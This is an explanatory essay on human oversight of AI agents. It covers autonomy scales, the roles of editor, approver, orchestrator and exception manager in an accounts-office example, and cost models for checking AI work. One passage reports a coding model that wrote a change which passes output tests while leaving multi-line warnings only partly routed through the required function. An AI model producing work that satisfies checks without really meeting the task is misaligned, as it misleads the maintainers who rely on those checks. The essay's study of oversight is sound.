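# The human role as AI works more independently, and the burden of checking its work

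## Levels of autonomy and the roles they give people

Human oversight of AI agents is the work of directing, checking and correcting AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence. When chatbots first became common, this mostly meant reading what a system had written and fixing it. Systems can now work for hours at a time, operate other software and run in groups. Their users increasingly approve actions, divide their attention among several systems, or hear about a task only when the system cannot finish it. Each of these roles requires a different kind of attention, and people miss different mistakes in each. Engineers and psychologists were studying how to divide work between people and automatic machines decades before chatbots existed, and they often described the division as a scale of levels, as many writers on AI agents do now.

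### Agents, autonomy and capability

An agent is an AI system that can act through tools, for example by running code, sending messages or filling in a web form. Autonomy is how much the agent does without a person's involvement. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a choice that developers make, separate from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent has little autonomy if its developers require it to consult its user before each action. The paper also describes an agent that can do almost nothing, because its only tool is a calculator, but has a high degree of autonomy because it runs continuously in the background of an application with nobody supervising it.

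In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out that an employee may be fully able to do a job and still need approval before doing it. Their framework for AI agents at ExxonMobil, the oil company where they work, therefore has two five-level scales, one for what an agent can do and one for what the company allows it to do. Reviewers choose a permission level no higher than the agent's capability level, based on the harm a mistake could cause, whether anyone could undo it, and who would answer for it. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay on the lowest three permission levels, where a person does the work with the agent's help or supervises the agent.

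Owners can also grant an agent more autonomy than it can handle. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) sent email, ran commands and managed files unaided, but they could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them. This matters most to a person who plans to see only the cases an agent hands over.

Autonomy and capability are easier to define separately than to test separately. Feng and colleagues suggest running an agent on a set of tasks without help, then adding a little more human help each round until it reaches a chosen score. They would base its level of autonomy on how much help it needed. Because this test measures what the agent can do, an agent that reaches the score alone would count as fully autonomous, even though its developers might sell it with a rule that it must ask before every step. In the ExxonMobil framework, the test score would go on the capability scale and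 the rule on the permission scale, which seems cleaner.

### Four ways to draw the scale

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) dealt with unmanned underwater vehicles with mechanical arms. Divers were reaching depths where they could no longer work safely, and nobody knew how to build a robot that could do the work by itself. The hope was that a computer could carry out short stretches of a job while a person on the surface gave the orders. The report set out ten levels for dividing the work between them. In the wording that later became standard, the person does everything at level 1. From levels 2 to 4 the computer offers a full set of options, then a short list, then a single suggestion, and the person still acts. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes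 it within a limited time. From level 7 up the computer acts first. It always reports back at level 7, reports on request at level 8, reports only when its own rules call for it at level 9, and ignores the person at level 10.

The ranking covers who decides and who acts, and much of its upper half is about who is informed. But a single number can't show how the level of automation varies within a task. A car's navigation system collects the traffic data and works out the route without the driver's help, but the driver decides whether to follow it and does all the steering. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. Designers can set a level of automation for each. The navigation system would score near the top on gathering and analysing,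 around the middle on deciding, and at the bottom on acting.

Feng and colleagues describe the person instead of the machine. Their five levels are five roles for the user, which they illustrate with one request, a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States:

- An *operator* plans the research and calls on the agent for help, such as a summary of a document or a suggested search.
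- A *collaborator* shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can edit anything or take over at any point.
- A *consultant* answers the agent's questions and requests changes while the agent plans and does most of the work. There may be no way to take over directly.
- An *approver* hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants a signature on a consequential step.
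- An *observer* can read the activity log and press an emergency off switch, and has no other influence.

The middle levels, where the person acts as a consultant or an approver, can look alike because the agent stops to ask something in both. An agent writing a report might ask a consultant what format to use, but it would pick the format itself before asking an approver for a yes or no.

Autonomy scales can confuse anyone who reads more than one, because they use the same word for different roles. For example, "consultant" describes the AI at level 2 of the scale by Morris and colleagues, but the user at level 3 of the scale by Feng and colleagues. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, sorts the published scales by whether they grade the agent's performance, the agent's role or the user's role.

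In 2026 Microsoft described four patterns that programmers had passed through in about four years. As *author*, the programmer writes the code and the AI suggests the next line. As *editor*, the programmer asks for a feature in ordinary language and reviews a full draft. A *director* hands over a whole task with a written specification and evaluates the finished product, and an *orchestrator* runs several agents at once on a shared list of outstanding work. The scheme's useful addition is the unit of work, the smallest thing a person must sign off on, which grows from a line of code to the entire list. Microsoft sells tools for this kind of work, and it bases the four patterns on its own description of the industry, not on an experiment. It also describes the patterns inconsistently, first as a progression that other office work is now repeating faster and later as "a diagnostic, not a progression".

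### Four roles in one accounts office

Four roles cover most of what people do with agents at work. They are easiest to tell apart when the work stays the same, so imagine a company that receives 400 invoices a month from its suppliers. With the help of AI, an accounts clerk reads each invoice, matches it to an order and proof of delivery, charges the cost to a budget, and pays the right amount into the right bank account.

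An **editor** reads and corrects each piece of AI output before anyone uses it. For example, the AI reads an invoice and drafts a payment record. The clerk compares the draft with the invoice, notices that the AI has charged a repair to the stationery budget, corrects it, and makes the payment. The clerk checks 400 drafts this way, and the obvious drawback is the time it takes. Some mistakes, called *escaped errors*, will still get through and take effect. In this role, they are likely to be ones that look right on the page, such as two swapped digits in a long account number.

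An **approver** permits or refuses an agent's plans or actions before the agent carries them out. The agent now has access to the company's bank. It does the matching itself, prepares the transfer and sends the clerk a payment request with the supplier's name and the sum. The clerk still makes 400 decisions, but sees much less information for each. If a fraudster sends an invoice in a real supplier's name with a different bank account on it, the request will look like all the others. To catch the fraud, the clerk would have to open the invoice and the supplier's file, as the editor does.

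An **orchestrator** sets work for several agents running at once and divides attention among them. For example, a clerk might have one agent read new invoices, a second write to suppliers about missing order numbers, a third search for duplicates, and a fourth compare the books with the bank statement. The clerk checks on whichever agent seems to need attention. Errors can now come from a mismatch between agents' work as well as from a single agent's mistakes. The second agent may tell a supplier that an invoice is on hold an hour after the first has paid it, and neither agent's work looks wrong when the clerk inspects it separately.

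An **exception manager** sees only the cases that an otherwise unattended AI system passes on. The agent now starts work when an invoice arrives, without a person telling it to. It pays invoices that satisfy the company's rules and *escalates* the rest (hands them to the clerk), such as those with a price above the agreed one, an unknown supplier, or a bank account that has changed since last time. If the agent escalates 12 of the month's 400 invoices, the clerk can think carefully about each of them but never sees the other 388. A forged invoice that satisfies every rule would therefore be paid without the clerk seeing it.

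People often describe these arrangements by where the person stands in relation to a loop of decision and action. With a human *in the loop*, nothing happens until the person acts. With a human *on the loop*, the system goes ahead while the person watches and can step in. A person who can neither act nor step in in time is *out of the loop*. Military writers have a similar pair of terms. *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, by Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, uses "management by consent" for a system that waits for approval and "management by exception" for one that allows a period for a veto. Management by exception differs from the exception manager's role, despite the similar name, because a military operator with a veto sees every decision as it comes up, while the clerk in the last arrangement sees 12 in 400.

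The editor and the approver are in the loop for every invoice, while the orchestrator is mostly on the loop. The exception manager is in the loop for 12 invoices and out of it for the other 388, unless the company also lets the manager see payments going through and stop them. A company with any of these arrangements could truthfully tell an auditor that it keeps a human in the loop. Haldar, who writes about agent design, calls the phrase a cop-out for this sort of reason, and asks whether the person is approving the final result, the path the agent took, its interpretation of the goal, or the evidence it relied on. When a clerk permits a transfer, the record doesn't show whether the clerk was confirming that the sum looked normal or that the goods had arrived.

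The table sets the published schemes against the four roles.

| Role | Sheridan and Verplank: level | Parasuraman and colleagues: functions left mainly to the person | Feng and colleagues: user role | Microsoft: pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editor | 4 | Deciding and acting | Operator or collaborator | Author, editor, sometimes director |
| Approver | 5 | Deciding | Partly operator, partly approver | No close match |
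| Orchestrator | No match | Differs from agent to agent | No match; one role for each agent | Orchestrator |
| Exception manager | 7 to 9 for most cases, 5 for those passed on | Deciding, in the cases passed on | Approver | Orchestrator |

The table and the scheme by Feng and colleagues differ most in how they use the word "approver". In their scheme, the agent consults an approver only when it is blocked or about to take a consequential step, so the role is closer to the clerk with 12 odd invoices than to the clerk who permits all 400 payments. An agent that waits for permission before every action is at the other end of their scale, with the operator. However, an operator also plans the work, and the approving clerk does not. Their observer has no place in the table because a person with only a log and an off switch cannot settle a case.

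Sheridan and Verplank's levels describe one person working with one machine, so they don't cover the orchestrator. Their level 9 is close to escalation, but a computer at that level reports something it has already done, while an agent that escalates an invoice leaves it unpaid. Microsoft's director does an editor's job on a much larger draft, as long as the director reads and corrects the work. A director who checks only whether the tests passed is acting as an approver. Microsoft's orchestrator both runs many agents and handles the exceptions they raise. The same person often does both jobs, but dividing attention among active agents makes different demands than waiting for a rare case to arrive.

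### Cases that do not fit on a ladder

A single product or team doesn't always fit on one level of these schemes. Staufer, Feng and colleagues, in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, tried to place 30 widely used agents on the five levels of Feng and colleagues and found that most covered a range. The 13 business platforms in the index were the clearest case. While someone is designing an agent on such a platform, choosing its triggers and limits by hand, the work is at level 1 or 2. Once the agent is running, an incoming email or a change in a database can set it off, and it often operates at levels 3 to 5 with nobody involved. An average of the two levels would not describe either phase. In the accounts office, a colleague might likewise spend a week checking every payment rule line by line, after which the rules would run unattended for a year.

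One chat product can cover a similar range, from answering questions to acting on websites. Staufer and colleagues worry that its users may not foresee which requests will set off a real action. Feng and colleagues say the one control a fully autonomous agent must have is an off switch, but the index lists no documented way to stop 4 of the 30 agents.

A ladder also combines two quantities that can vary separately. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, distinguishes how far a single agent may go by itself from how many agents a person coordinates. A programmer running ten agents that all stop for permission every few minutes may have a far more tiring day than one who leaves a single agent alone with a hard goal, even though the ten agents appear to be at a lower level of autonomy. Osmani adds that engineers commonly move between levels several times within one task. *An Autonomy Aware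 Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) separately grades who starts a task, who breaks it into parts, who carries it out and who may change the way of working. In the accounts office, the move to exception handling changes who starts the task, which a scale of deciding and acting would not show.

The harm an error can do is also separate from the agent's level of autonomy. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) argues that whether an action can be undone depends on the action, not on who authorised it. An agent that files an invoice under the wrong budget may have the same level of autonomy as one that sends money to a thief. The company can correct the filing a week later, but it may not be able to recover the money.

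The most troubling cases are those in which a person supervises a system they cannot follow. The Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, has one mode in which an operator must approve each launch and another in which the operator can only veto it. Cummings and colleagues report that crews typically left it in the veto mode, which gave them about 15 seconds to intervene. Radar signals from neighbouring batteries sometimes put false targets on the screen, and 15 seconds was too short to check both whether a target was real and whether it was friendly. In March and April 2003, Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18. Cummings and colleagues trace the accidents at least partly to a poor understanding of what human supervisors can do. The veto mode is level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, but for an operator who cannot evaluate the target in the time allowed,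 it works like level 7, where the machine acts and then reports.

More time would not always solve this problem. Cummings and colleagues also describe early results with two displays for assigning missiles to missions. Military users found that the detailed display gave them too much work. The more automated display took less work, but they felt it left out information they needed to understand the problem fully. Feng and colleagues suggest that where the material is too complex for the user to grasp, the user's involvement may introduce errors the agent alone would have avoided. This is an argument for removing the nominal supervisor, and it may be right in some settings. Someone else would then have to establish that the agent's work is sound, and the scale does not specify who.

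### Whether levels are worth keeping

Automation researchers, including some who drew up the scales, have long objected to the idea that a fixed quantity of work passes from the human to the machine as the level rises, which is how a numbered scale makes it look. Sheridan's paper with Parasuraman and Wickens starts from the premise that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". Bainbridge had already warned in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating a process may expand the problems with its human operator. The clerk who moves from editing to handling exceptions does fewer checks, but they are harder and involve more unusual cases, and the clerk has less recent practice with ordinary ones.

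The objection has some experimental support. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports a study of people working with an automated system on a control task. When the person and the system generated options jointly, performance was significantly worse than when either did it alone. If levels marked even steps in a handover, joint performance should have fallen between the two. Automating the choice among options reduced operators' workload and improved their grasp of the situation, but improved results only slightly. This was one laboratory task, and its findings may not carry over to offices or control rooms. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with an earlier commentator, Kaber, that the existing models may not describe how operators behave in complex operating environments. The evidence therefore gives little reason to trust a level to predict how well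 a person and a machine will perform together.

In *Mind The Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) review eleven legal and policy frameworks and argue for abandoning degrees of autonomy altogether. They distinguish agents from ordinary models by structure. An agent runs in a loop, acting through tools and responding to the results, while an ordinary model produces one answer and stops. This works well as a test of whether something is an agent, but it seems a weaker reason to ignore differences in autonomy between agents. Two copies of the same invoice agent can run in the same loop with the same tools, yet one may pause before every transfer and the other only before transfers above 10,000 euros. Regulators have good reason to care about that difference, which lies in the permissions and surrounding code that Osmond and Jego want them to examine.

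Levels are still useful for recording who must check what. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* uses them to set where the checkpoints go, who is accountable for each decision, and how errors come to light. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) ties stricter controls to the higher levels of Feng and colleagues. According to Zheng and colleagues, the kind of failure also changes. While people supervise an agent's steps, a failure is an unwanted action that someone had a chance to stop. Once people set only the goals and limits, failures come more often from the design. If a forged invoice gets past the approving clerk, the company should look at what the clerk saw when giving permission. If the same invoice never reached the exception manager, the company should look at the rules and at whoever was responsible for testing them.

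Autonomy levels work best when a company sets them for one kind of action at a time. The accounts office might let the agent read and match invoices unattended and pay known suppliers up to a limit, but require it to get permission before changing anyone's bank details. The levels then form a list of checks, each assigned to a named person who may have had no part in drawing up the list. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) observes that in most of these frameworks, developers set the autonomy first and the human role follows from it, and that the person who works with the agent is not always the one who chose its level or who benefits from it. A clerk can be answerable for a payment they never saw because of settings someone else chose.

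## What checking costs and when it pays

The **verification burden** of AI work is the time, attention and skill people need to check that the work is right and fix what is wrong. Checking takes time even when it finds no errors. Estimates of the time AI saves often leave out part of this burden, because the AI's share of a job is short and easy to time, while much of the checking happens later and may fall to someone else.

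In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) imagines two analysts who each ask an AI for a one-page brief that would take 90 minutes to write by hand. One checks the draft against the company filings behind it, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six. The second analyst finishes 28 minutes sooner, but that brief still contains two wrong figures that somebody will have to deal with.

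### The parts of the burden

Suppose the accounts clerk asks an AI system to reconcile a supplier's monthly statement with the company's own books, which takes an hour by hand. The clerk first has to understand the draft, including which records the AI used and how it explains each difference between the two sets of figures. The clerk then has to detect errors. For example, the AI may have attributed a gap of 900 euros to a late delivery when no delivery was late. Next, the clerk has to find the cause, because if the AI mistook a credit note for an invoice, it may have done the same elsewhere. Finally, the clerk has to correct the wrong entry and any total that included it.

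An error can be easy to detect but hard to trace. A clerk can see that a total is wrong if it is 900 euros out, but can't tell from that which of 50 entries to check. Understanding the accounts takes separate work only when the AI does the reconciliation, because someone who does it by hand learns them along the way.

### The cost of trying the AI once

The simplest way to use the AI is to try it once, check the result, and do the task by hand if the result looks wrong. Starting again by hand takes the place of finding the cause and repairing it. The expected cost then depends on seven quantities, given here with invented but plausible values:

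- H, the time the task takes by hand: 60 minutes
- p, the time to set the AI up with instructions and files: 5 minutes
- r, the time to review the result: 15 minutes
- w, the chance that the AI's work is right: 0.8
- d, the chance that the clerk rejects work that is wrong (the detection rate): 0.7
- f, the chance that the clerk rejects work that is right (the false rejection rate): 0.05
- L, the loss from each escaped error, in minutes spent putting it right later

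The clerk always spends p + r, or 20 minutes. What follows depends on the AI's work and the clerk's verdict.

| AI's work | Clerk's verdict | Chance | Further cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepts | w(1 − f) = 0.76 | None |
| Right | Rejects | wf = 0.04 | H |
| Wrong | Rejects | (1 − w)d = 0.14 | H |
| Wrong | Accepts | (1 − w)(1 − d) = 0.06 | L |

Adding these up gives the expected cost of one task:

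p + r + [(1 − w)d + wf]H + (1 − w)(1 − d)L

With the values above, the clerk redoes 18% of the tasks, which adds an average of 10.8 minutes per task, and 6% of tasks contain an escaped error. The average time per task is therefore 30.8 + 0.06L minutes. If an escaped error takes 300 minutes to sort out, the total is 48.8 minutes and the AI saves about 11. If it takes 600 minutes, with the same tool and the same clerk, the total is 66.8 minutes and working by hand would be faster.

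The two methods break even when L is about 487 minutes. Lijo calls this value the break-even defect cost and recommends publishing it instead of a single estimate of time saved, because a wrong number in a board memo does far more damage than a wrong colour on a slide. Readers who know their own losses can then see whether they fall above or below it.

The clerk could also skip the check, for an expected total of 5 + 0.2L minutes. That is the best choice when L is below about 184 minutes. Between 184 and 487 it is best to use the AI and check its work, and above 487 it is best to do the task by hand. So checking is worthwhile only in a middle range, and a small change in the clerk's skill can move a task out of it. At L = 450, using the AI and checking has an expected total of 57.8 minutes for a clerk who detects 70% of errors, but 61.7 minutes for one who detects 65%, who should do the task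 by hand instead.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) prove a general version of this result in *Delegation and Verification under AI*. In their model, arbitrarily small differences in checking ability can switch a worker between manual work, checked use of AI and unchecked use. They also separate the worker's loss from the employer's. Suppose an undetected error loses the company 600 minutes, but only 150 of those fall on the clerk. Even a diligent clerk who judges the AI correctly would save the most time by sending its work on without reading it, while the company would want the task done by hand.

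### When people make mistakes too

The comparison so far favors work by hand, because it assumes that the clerk makes no errors. Let h be the chance that a task done by hand contains an error, and assume that such an error does as much damage as an AI error and that nobody checks for it. Working by hand then costs H + hL. The AI route also gets more expensive, because the clerk can make a mistake when redoing a rejected task, but only 18% of tasks are redone.

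If the clerk's error rate, h, is 0.05 and the loss from an error, L, is 600 minutes, working by hand comes to 90 minutes and using the AI comes to 72.2. The AI is now the better choice, which it wasn't in the previous calculation, and the break-even loss rises from 487 minutes to about 1,540. Once h passes roughly 7.3%, the AI route lets through fewer errors than the clerk would make alone, so it is worth using however large the loss. To judge whether an AI tool is worth the checking it requires, an organisation therefore needs to know the error rate of the people the tool would replace, which few organisations seem to measure.

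### Expert review in GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is a rare case in which researchers timed the review of AI work across many professions. The researchers collected tasks from experienced professionals in 44 occupations, then asked other experts to compare the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. For the 220 tasks in the main comparison, the professionals took 404 minutes on average to do the work themselves, while an expert took 109 minutes to assess an AI result.

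GPT-5 produced its work about 90 times as fast as the professionals did, and OpenAI's announcement, which Lijo quotes, described frontier models as "roughly 100x faster". But the experts preferred GPT-5's work to the professional's in only 39% of comparisons. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated how long a task would take if an expert tried GPT-5 once, reviewed the result, and did the task by hand whenever it fell short. The model takes about 4.5 minutes and the review takes 109, and in 61% of cases the expert then spends 404 minutes doing the task by hand. The average is 360 minutes, only 1.12 times as fast as doing every task by hand. If the expert keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough, the speedup reaches 1.39. GPT-4o, an older model whose work was preferred in 12.5% of comparisons, would have slowed the expert down.

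This calculation assumes that any work that fails to beat a professional's must be redone, though plenty of that work is usable. When other experts reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losing entries, they most often rated them "acceptable but subpar", and rated only about 29% bad or catastrophic. If an expert redid only the bad or catastrophic entries, the same arithmetic would give a speedup of at least 2.2.

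It is also generous because it assumes the reviewer finds every failure (d is 1 and f is 0), so L has no effect. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, flaws in the professionals' own work, and the time it takes to review that work. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing entries as catastrophic, a category that includes mistakes such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. Those entries make up at most about 2% of all tasks. Yet if reviewers missed all of them, an average loss of about 47 hours on each would cancel the time saved by trying GPT-5 once.

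The 109 minutes is also an imperfect measure of how long checking takes, because the experts were ranking pieces of work side by side. A person about to take responsibility for one of them might read it more carefully, or might know the job well enough to read it faster.

GPT-5 is more than a year old, and newer models would win more often. But Lijo points out that even a GPT-5 that never lost would speed the expert up by only 3.6 times, because the expert would still have to review its work. Better models still need that review. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research institute, and none of them met the institute's standard for an employee.

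### Why some work is cheap to check

In GDPval, reviewing the work took about a quarter as long as doing it. This ratio varies greatly between kinds of work and matters more than almost anything else in the formula. If the clerk needed 55 minutes to review the reconciliation, even an AI that was always right would save no time.

Some answers are much easier to confirm than to find. Finding the two prime numbers that multiply to give a large number can take a long search, but anyone with a computer can check a proposed pair by multiplying them. Similarly, it is easy to spot a clash between two lessons in a school timetable that was hard to draw up. Checking is also easy when each claim cites a record the reviewer trusts, such as the page of a filing that contains the figure.

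Checking for omissions usually takes the most work. Suppose an AI reports five pairs of duplicate invoices among the month's 400. A clerk can check those five pairs in a few minutes, but to find out whether there is a sixth, the clerk has to search all 400 invoices, which is the job the AI was meant to do. Work that rests on judgement is also hard to check. The obvious way to test an estimate of a company's value is to make another estimate, but if the two differ, the reviewer still doesn't know which is wrong. Huang and colleagues assume, for much the same reason, that checking takes more effort as it goes deeper. A first look catches the obvious errors, and later checks require recalculation, outside sources or a specialist.

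Software has both kinds of check. Running a set of tests takes almost no effort, but maintainers want more than code that passes them. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe a task in which the model Claude Opus 4.8 had to send all of a program's warnings through one new function. For warnings several lines long, it sent the first line through the function and wrote the rest directly to the screen. The result looks identical to a user, so a test of the output would pass. But if somebody later changes where the function sends its warnings, the first line will go to the new place and the rest will still go to the screen. A maintainer would refuse the change, but would have to read the code to find the problem.

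Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) measures how well AI models meet this standard. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, had more than 20 open-source developers build tasks from programs they maintain and write down what they would require before accepting a solution. Some requirements are blockers, and a solution that fails one scores zero because a maintainer would refuse it. Other solutions are scored for overall quality. At the launch in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra second with 42.8%. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for its newer Claude Fable 5.2.

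These scores are lower limits on acceptance rates. Refused solutions count as zero and accepted ones count for at most 100%, so maintainers would accept at least 45.5% of Opus 5.5's solutions by these criteria, and probably more. With w at 0.455 and everything else as in the reconciliation example, using the AI would save time only if an escaped error led to less than about 96 minutes of lost time. That figure is pessimistic for everyday programming, because Cognition chose difficult tasks and a maintainer who refuses a change normally asks for corrections instead of rewriting it from scratch.

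Many of the new requirements concern what Cognition calls thoroughness. For example, a request may describe a bug in one part of a program when a similar part has the same bug. If the agent fixes only the first, its change is correct but incomplete. To find the second, the reviewer has to look at code the agent didn't change, much as the clerk would have to search for the sixth pair of duplicates.

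Building these checks also took a lot of work, with each developer spending over 40 hours on a task. Cognition also audited the human solutions that the projects had adopted, and often found subtle cases they didn't handle. In 80% of the tasks, the final reference solution differs from the one the project had accepted. Not every difference is necessarily a correction, but in one audit Cognition found a security hole in code that a human maintainer had approved.

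### More output for the same reviewers

Better AI reduces the number of errors in each piece of work, but not necessarily the total number that escape review, because people may check less carefully and produce more. In the reconciliation example, 0.06 errors escape per task. Suppose a new model raises w from 0.8 to 0.95. Errors become rare and the remaining ones are harder to see, so the clerk's detection rate falls from 0.7 to 0.4. The escape rate per task still halves, to 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03. But if the AI's convenience leads the company to do five times as many reconciliations, 0.15 errors escape for each task it used to do, two and a half times as many as before. To hold the total at 0.06, the clerk would have to detect 76% of errors, and review would take five times as many hours.

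The better model may still be worth using, since each task costs less than before and the extra reconciliations may be useful. But the clerk has to handle more supplier disputes even as the error rate per task falls, so someone who looks only at that rate will think the problem is shrinking.

A fall in a reviewer's detection rate does not necessarily mean the reviewer has become careless. Lijo analyses a reviewer who searches for an error, with each further minute less likely than the last to find one. It makes sense to continue until the remaining risk falls to a fixed threshold, which depends on how long errors take to find and how much harm they do if missed. A better AI's work starts closer to the threshold, so the reviewer reaches it sooner and stops at the same level of risk. Checking takes less time, but the finished work is no more reliable until the AI's error rate drops below the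 threshold, at which point the reviewer should stop checking altogether.

If catching 70% of errors was the right amount of effort for the clerk when 20% of drafts were wrong, then an undetected error in 6% of drafts was an acceptable risk. A model that is wrong 5% of the time is already below that level, so the clerk should stop checking. At five times the volume, 0.25 errors would then escape for each original task. The exact result depends on Lijo's assumption about how searching works, and under other assumptions the escape rate changes as the model improves.

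Lijo's model also estimates the time lost by misjudging how reliable an AI is. In one example, a reviewer needs five minutes on average to find an error, a missed error wastes ten hours, and a repair takes ten minutes. If this reviewer believes the AI is ten times as reliable as it is, they can spend about 12 fewer minutes on each task, but they lose a net 33.5 minutes once missed errors are counted. If they believe it is ten times less reliable than it is, they lose only about seven minutes. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer that checked short briefs containing nine figures each. When Lijo understated the error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief and missed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. People may not respond in the same way.

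Software companies show signs of this pressure. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) reports figures from Faros AI, which followed 22,000 developers as their teams moved from light to heavy use of AI. The median review took more than five times as long, changes merged without review rose by 31.3%, and incidents per change more than tripled. As Osmani warns, Faros sells products in this market. Other things may also have changed in these teams at the same time. Osmani also contrasts a fourfold difference in the amount of code written with a productivity gain of about 12%. That contrast is less reliable than it seems, because the first figure compares AI users with non-users, while the second compares AI users with themselves a year earlier.

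The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, shows how the reviewing load grows when papers become easier to write and the number of reviewers stays roughly fixed. The conference received about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years, and its public list for 2027 shows 1,665. According to *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important problems without understanding them, and the committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, or perhaps many more without new rules. The committee has 99 members, so if three of them read each paper, each member would have about 50 to read. Outside reviewers take some of the load, but they come from the same community that is writing the papers.

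The organisers responded by making authors do more of the work. STOC's *Call for Papers* limits each author to five submissions, puts names on papers that used to be anonymous, and requires a 20 to 30 minute video in which an author explains the result. Watching every video would take around 700 hours, so the organisers don't ask reviewers to do it. However, STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow a reviewer to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

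That makes the video a quicker substitute for reading a proof, but it can mislead reviewers in both directions. An author may understand an argument well and still have it wrong, and a correct proof may be turned down because of a bad talk, which is a false rejection in the formula. The organisers' answer to part of this is that they want speakers who can answer questions about their work, so a correct paper isn't enough if its author can't explain it. They describe the rules as experiments, and decisions are due in February 2027. Reviewers may also use AI, which could raise their capacity, though they remain responsible for the verdict.

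### Whether the total can fall

The STOC rules move part of the checking to an earlier stage and to different people. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue that the same happens whenever people stop supervising an agent step by step. Before the agent starts, someone has to decide what it may touch and which actions need permission. While it runs, the system has to keep records and allow someone to interrupt. Afterwards, someone must check the result and repair any damage. If someone objects to what the agent did, the organisation needs evidence and a way to hear the complaint. Shi and DiFranzo call this the reduced-supervision paradox. An agent is useful because nobody has to watch it, but the less people watch it, the more they rely on these arrangements.

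They looked for such arrangements in 63 public documents about agents, mostly research papers. Of these, 40 made clear how the agent used its tools, and 37 made clear how the system recorded its actions. Only 6 made clear where a person or policy could stop the agent before a consequential action. Four described an independent check on the agent's work, 2 described a way to undo the effects of its actions, and 1 described a way to challenge them. One person did most of the classifying, and a system may have controls that its documentation doesn't mention. Still, the pattern suggests that developers have thought more about recording what agents do than about who will act on the record.

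None of this shows that the total amount of checking stays the same. Shi and DiFranzo say the labour moves rather than vanishes, but it could still shrink a great deal in the process, and they did not measure how long any of it takes.

The accounts office gives a rough idea of what the answer depends on. Suppose an editor spends three minutes on each of 400 invoices a month, or 1,200 minutes. Under the exception-handling arrangement, the clerk spends 15 minutes on each of the 12 invoices the agent passes on and three minutes on each of 40 others picked at random. Writing and testing the payment rules takes 20 hours, or 100 minutes a month over a year. The total is 400 minutes a month, a saving of two thirds. If each missed error takes 300 minutes to deal with, the saving would disappear if this arrangement let through three more errors a month than the editor did.

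So the total can fall a lot when the work is repetitive enough to spread the 20 hours spent on the rules over thousands of cases. A company that processed a dozen unusual contracts a year would get very little back for those hours. Unattended errors must also stay rare, and finding out whether they do takes a lot of checking. Three extra errors a month is less than 1% of the invoices the clerk no longer sees. By the statistical rule that Lijo uses, the office would need about 430 checks in a row without an error to be 95% confident that the agent's error rate was below 0.7%. That is more than a month of the editor's old job, and the office would have to repeat it after a significant change to the model or the rules. The calculation also assumes that the checks catch every error. If they catch 70%, the office could conclude from the same result only that the error rate was below about 1%,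 which isn't low enough.

Making each check quicker is a more dependable way to reduce the total burden. In Lijo's model, when errors become quicker to find, fewer go undetected and the total burden falls, including the burden of dealing with those that do. A more accurate AI mostly shortens the work until it is good enough for checking to stop.

Whether checking is worthwhile also depends on whose time is counted. Shi and DiFranzo worry that people who never chose to use the agent and can't see its records will have to prove and repair its errors. In the accounts office, those people would be the suppliers. If the agent sends a payment to the wrong account, the supplier may spend two days on the phone establishing that the money never arrived. A company that counts only its own clerk's hours would still report a saving for the month.

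## The editor, who checks one draft at a time

In the supplier statement example, the clerk worked as an editor and rejected 70% of the wrong drafts and 5% of the right ones. Both rates were invented. Experiments with consultants, programmers and radiologists suggest that real rates vary widely. They depend on what the AI shows people, how reliable people think it is, and how carefully they check the drafts.

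### Accepting too much and accepting too little

**Over-reliance** is accepting AI output that is wrong, and **under-reliance** is rejecting output that is right. The table shows both for 100 reconciliations, of which the AI gets 80 right. The first number in each cell is for the clerk in the earlier example. The second is for the same clerk a month later, after a supplier complained about an error and the clerk started rejecting any draft that looked at all odd.

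| | Clerk accepts | Clerk rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Draft is right | Correct acceptance: 76, then 60 | Under-reliance: 4, then 20 |
| Draft is wrong | Over-reliance: 6, then 2 | Correct rejection: 14, then 18 |

Over-reliance falls from six drafts to two, but under-reliance rises from four to 20 because many correct drafts also look odd. The clerk now redoes 38 reconciliations by hand instead of 18. At an hour each, the clerk spends 20 extra hours to stop four errors, which makes sense only if each missed error would waste more than five hours.

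The clerk has become more suspicious without getting better at telling good drafts from bad ones. If the delivery records appeared next to each entry, the clerk might accept fewer bad drafts and reject fewer good ones. It is therefore worth asking whether an aid for editors changes how suspicious they are or how much evidence they can see. A trial that counts only how often people followed wrong advice can't show which, since a tool that made people reject everything would get a perfect score.

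### Why a finished draft is hard to check

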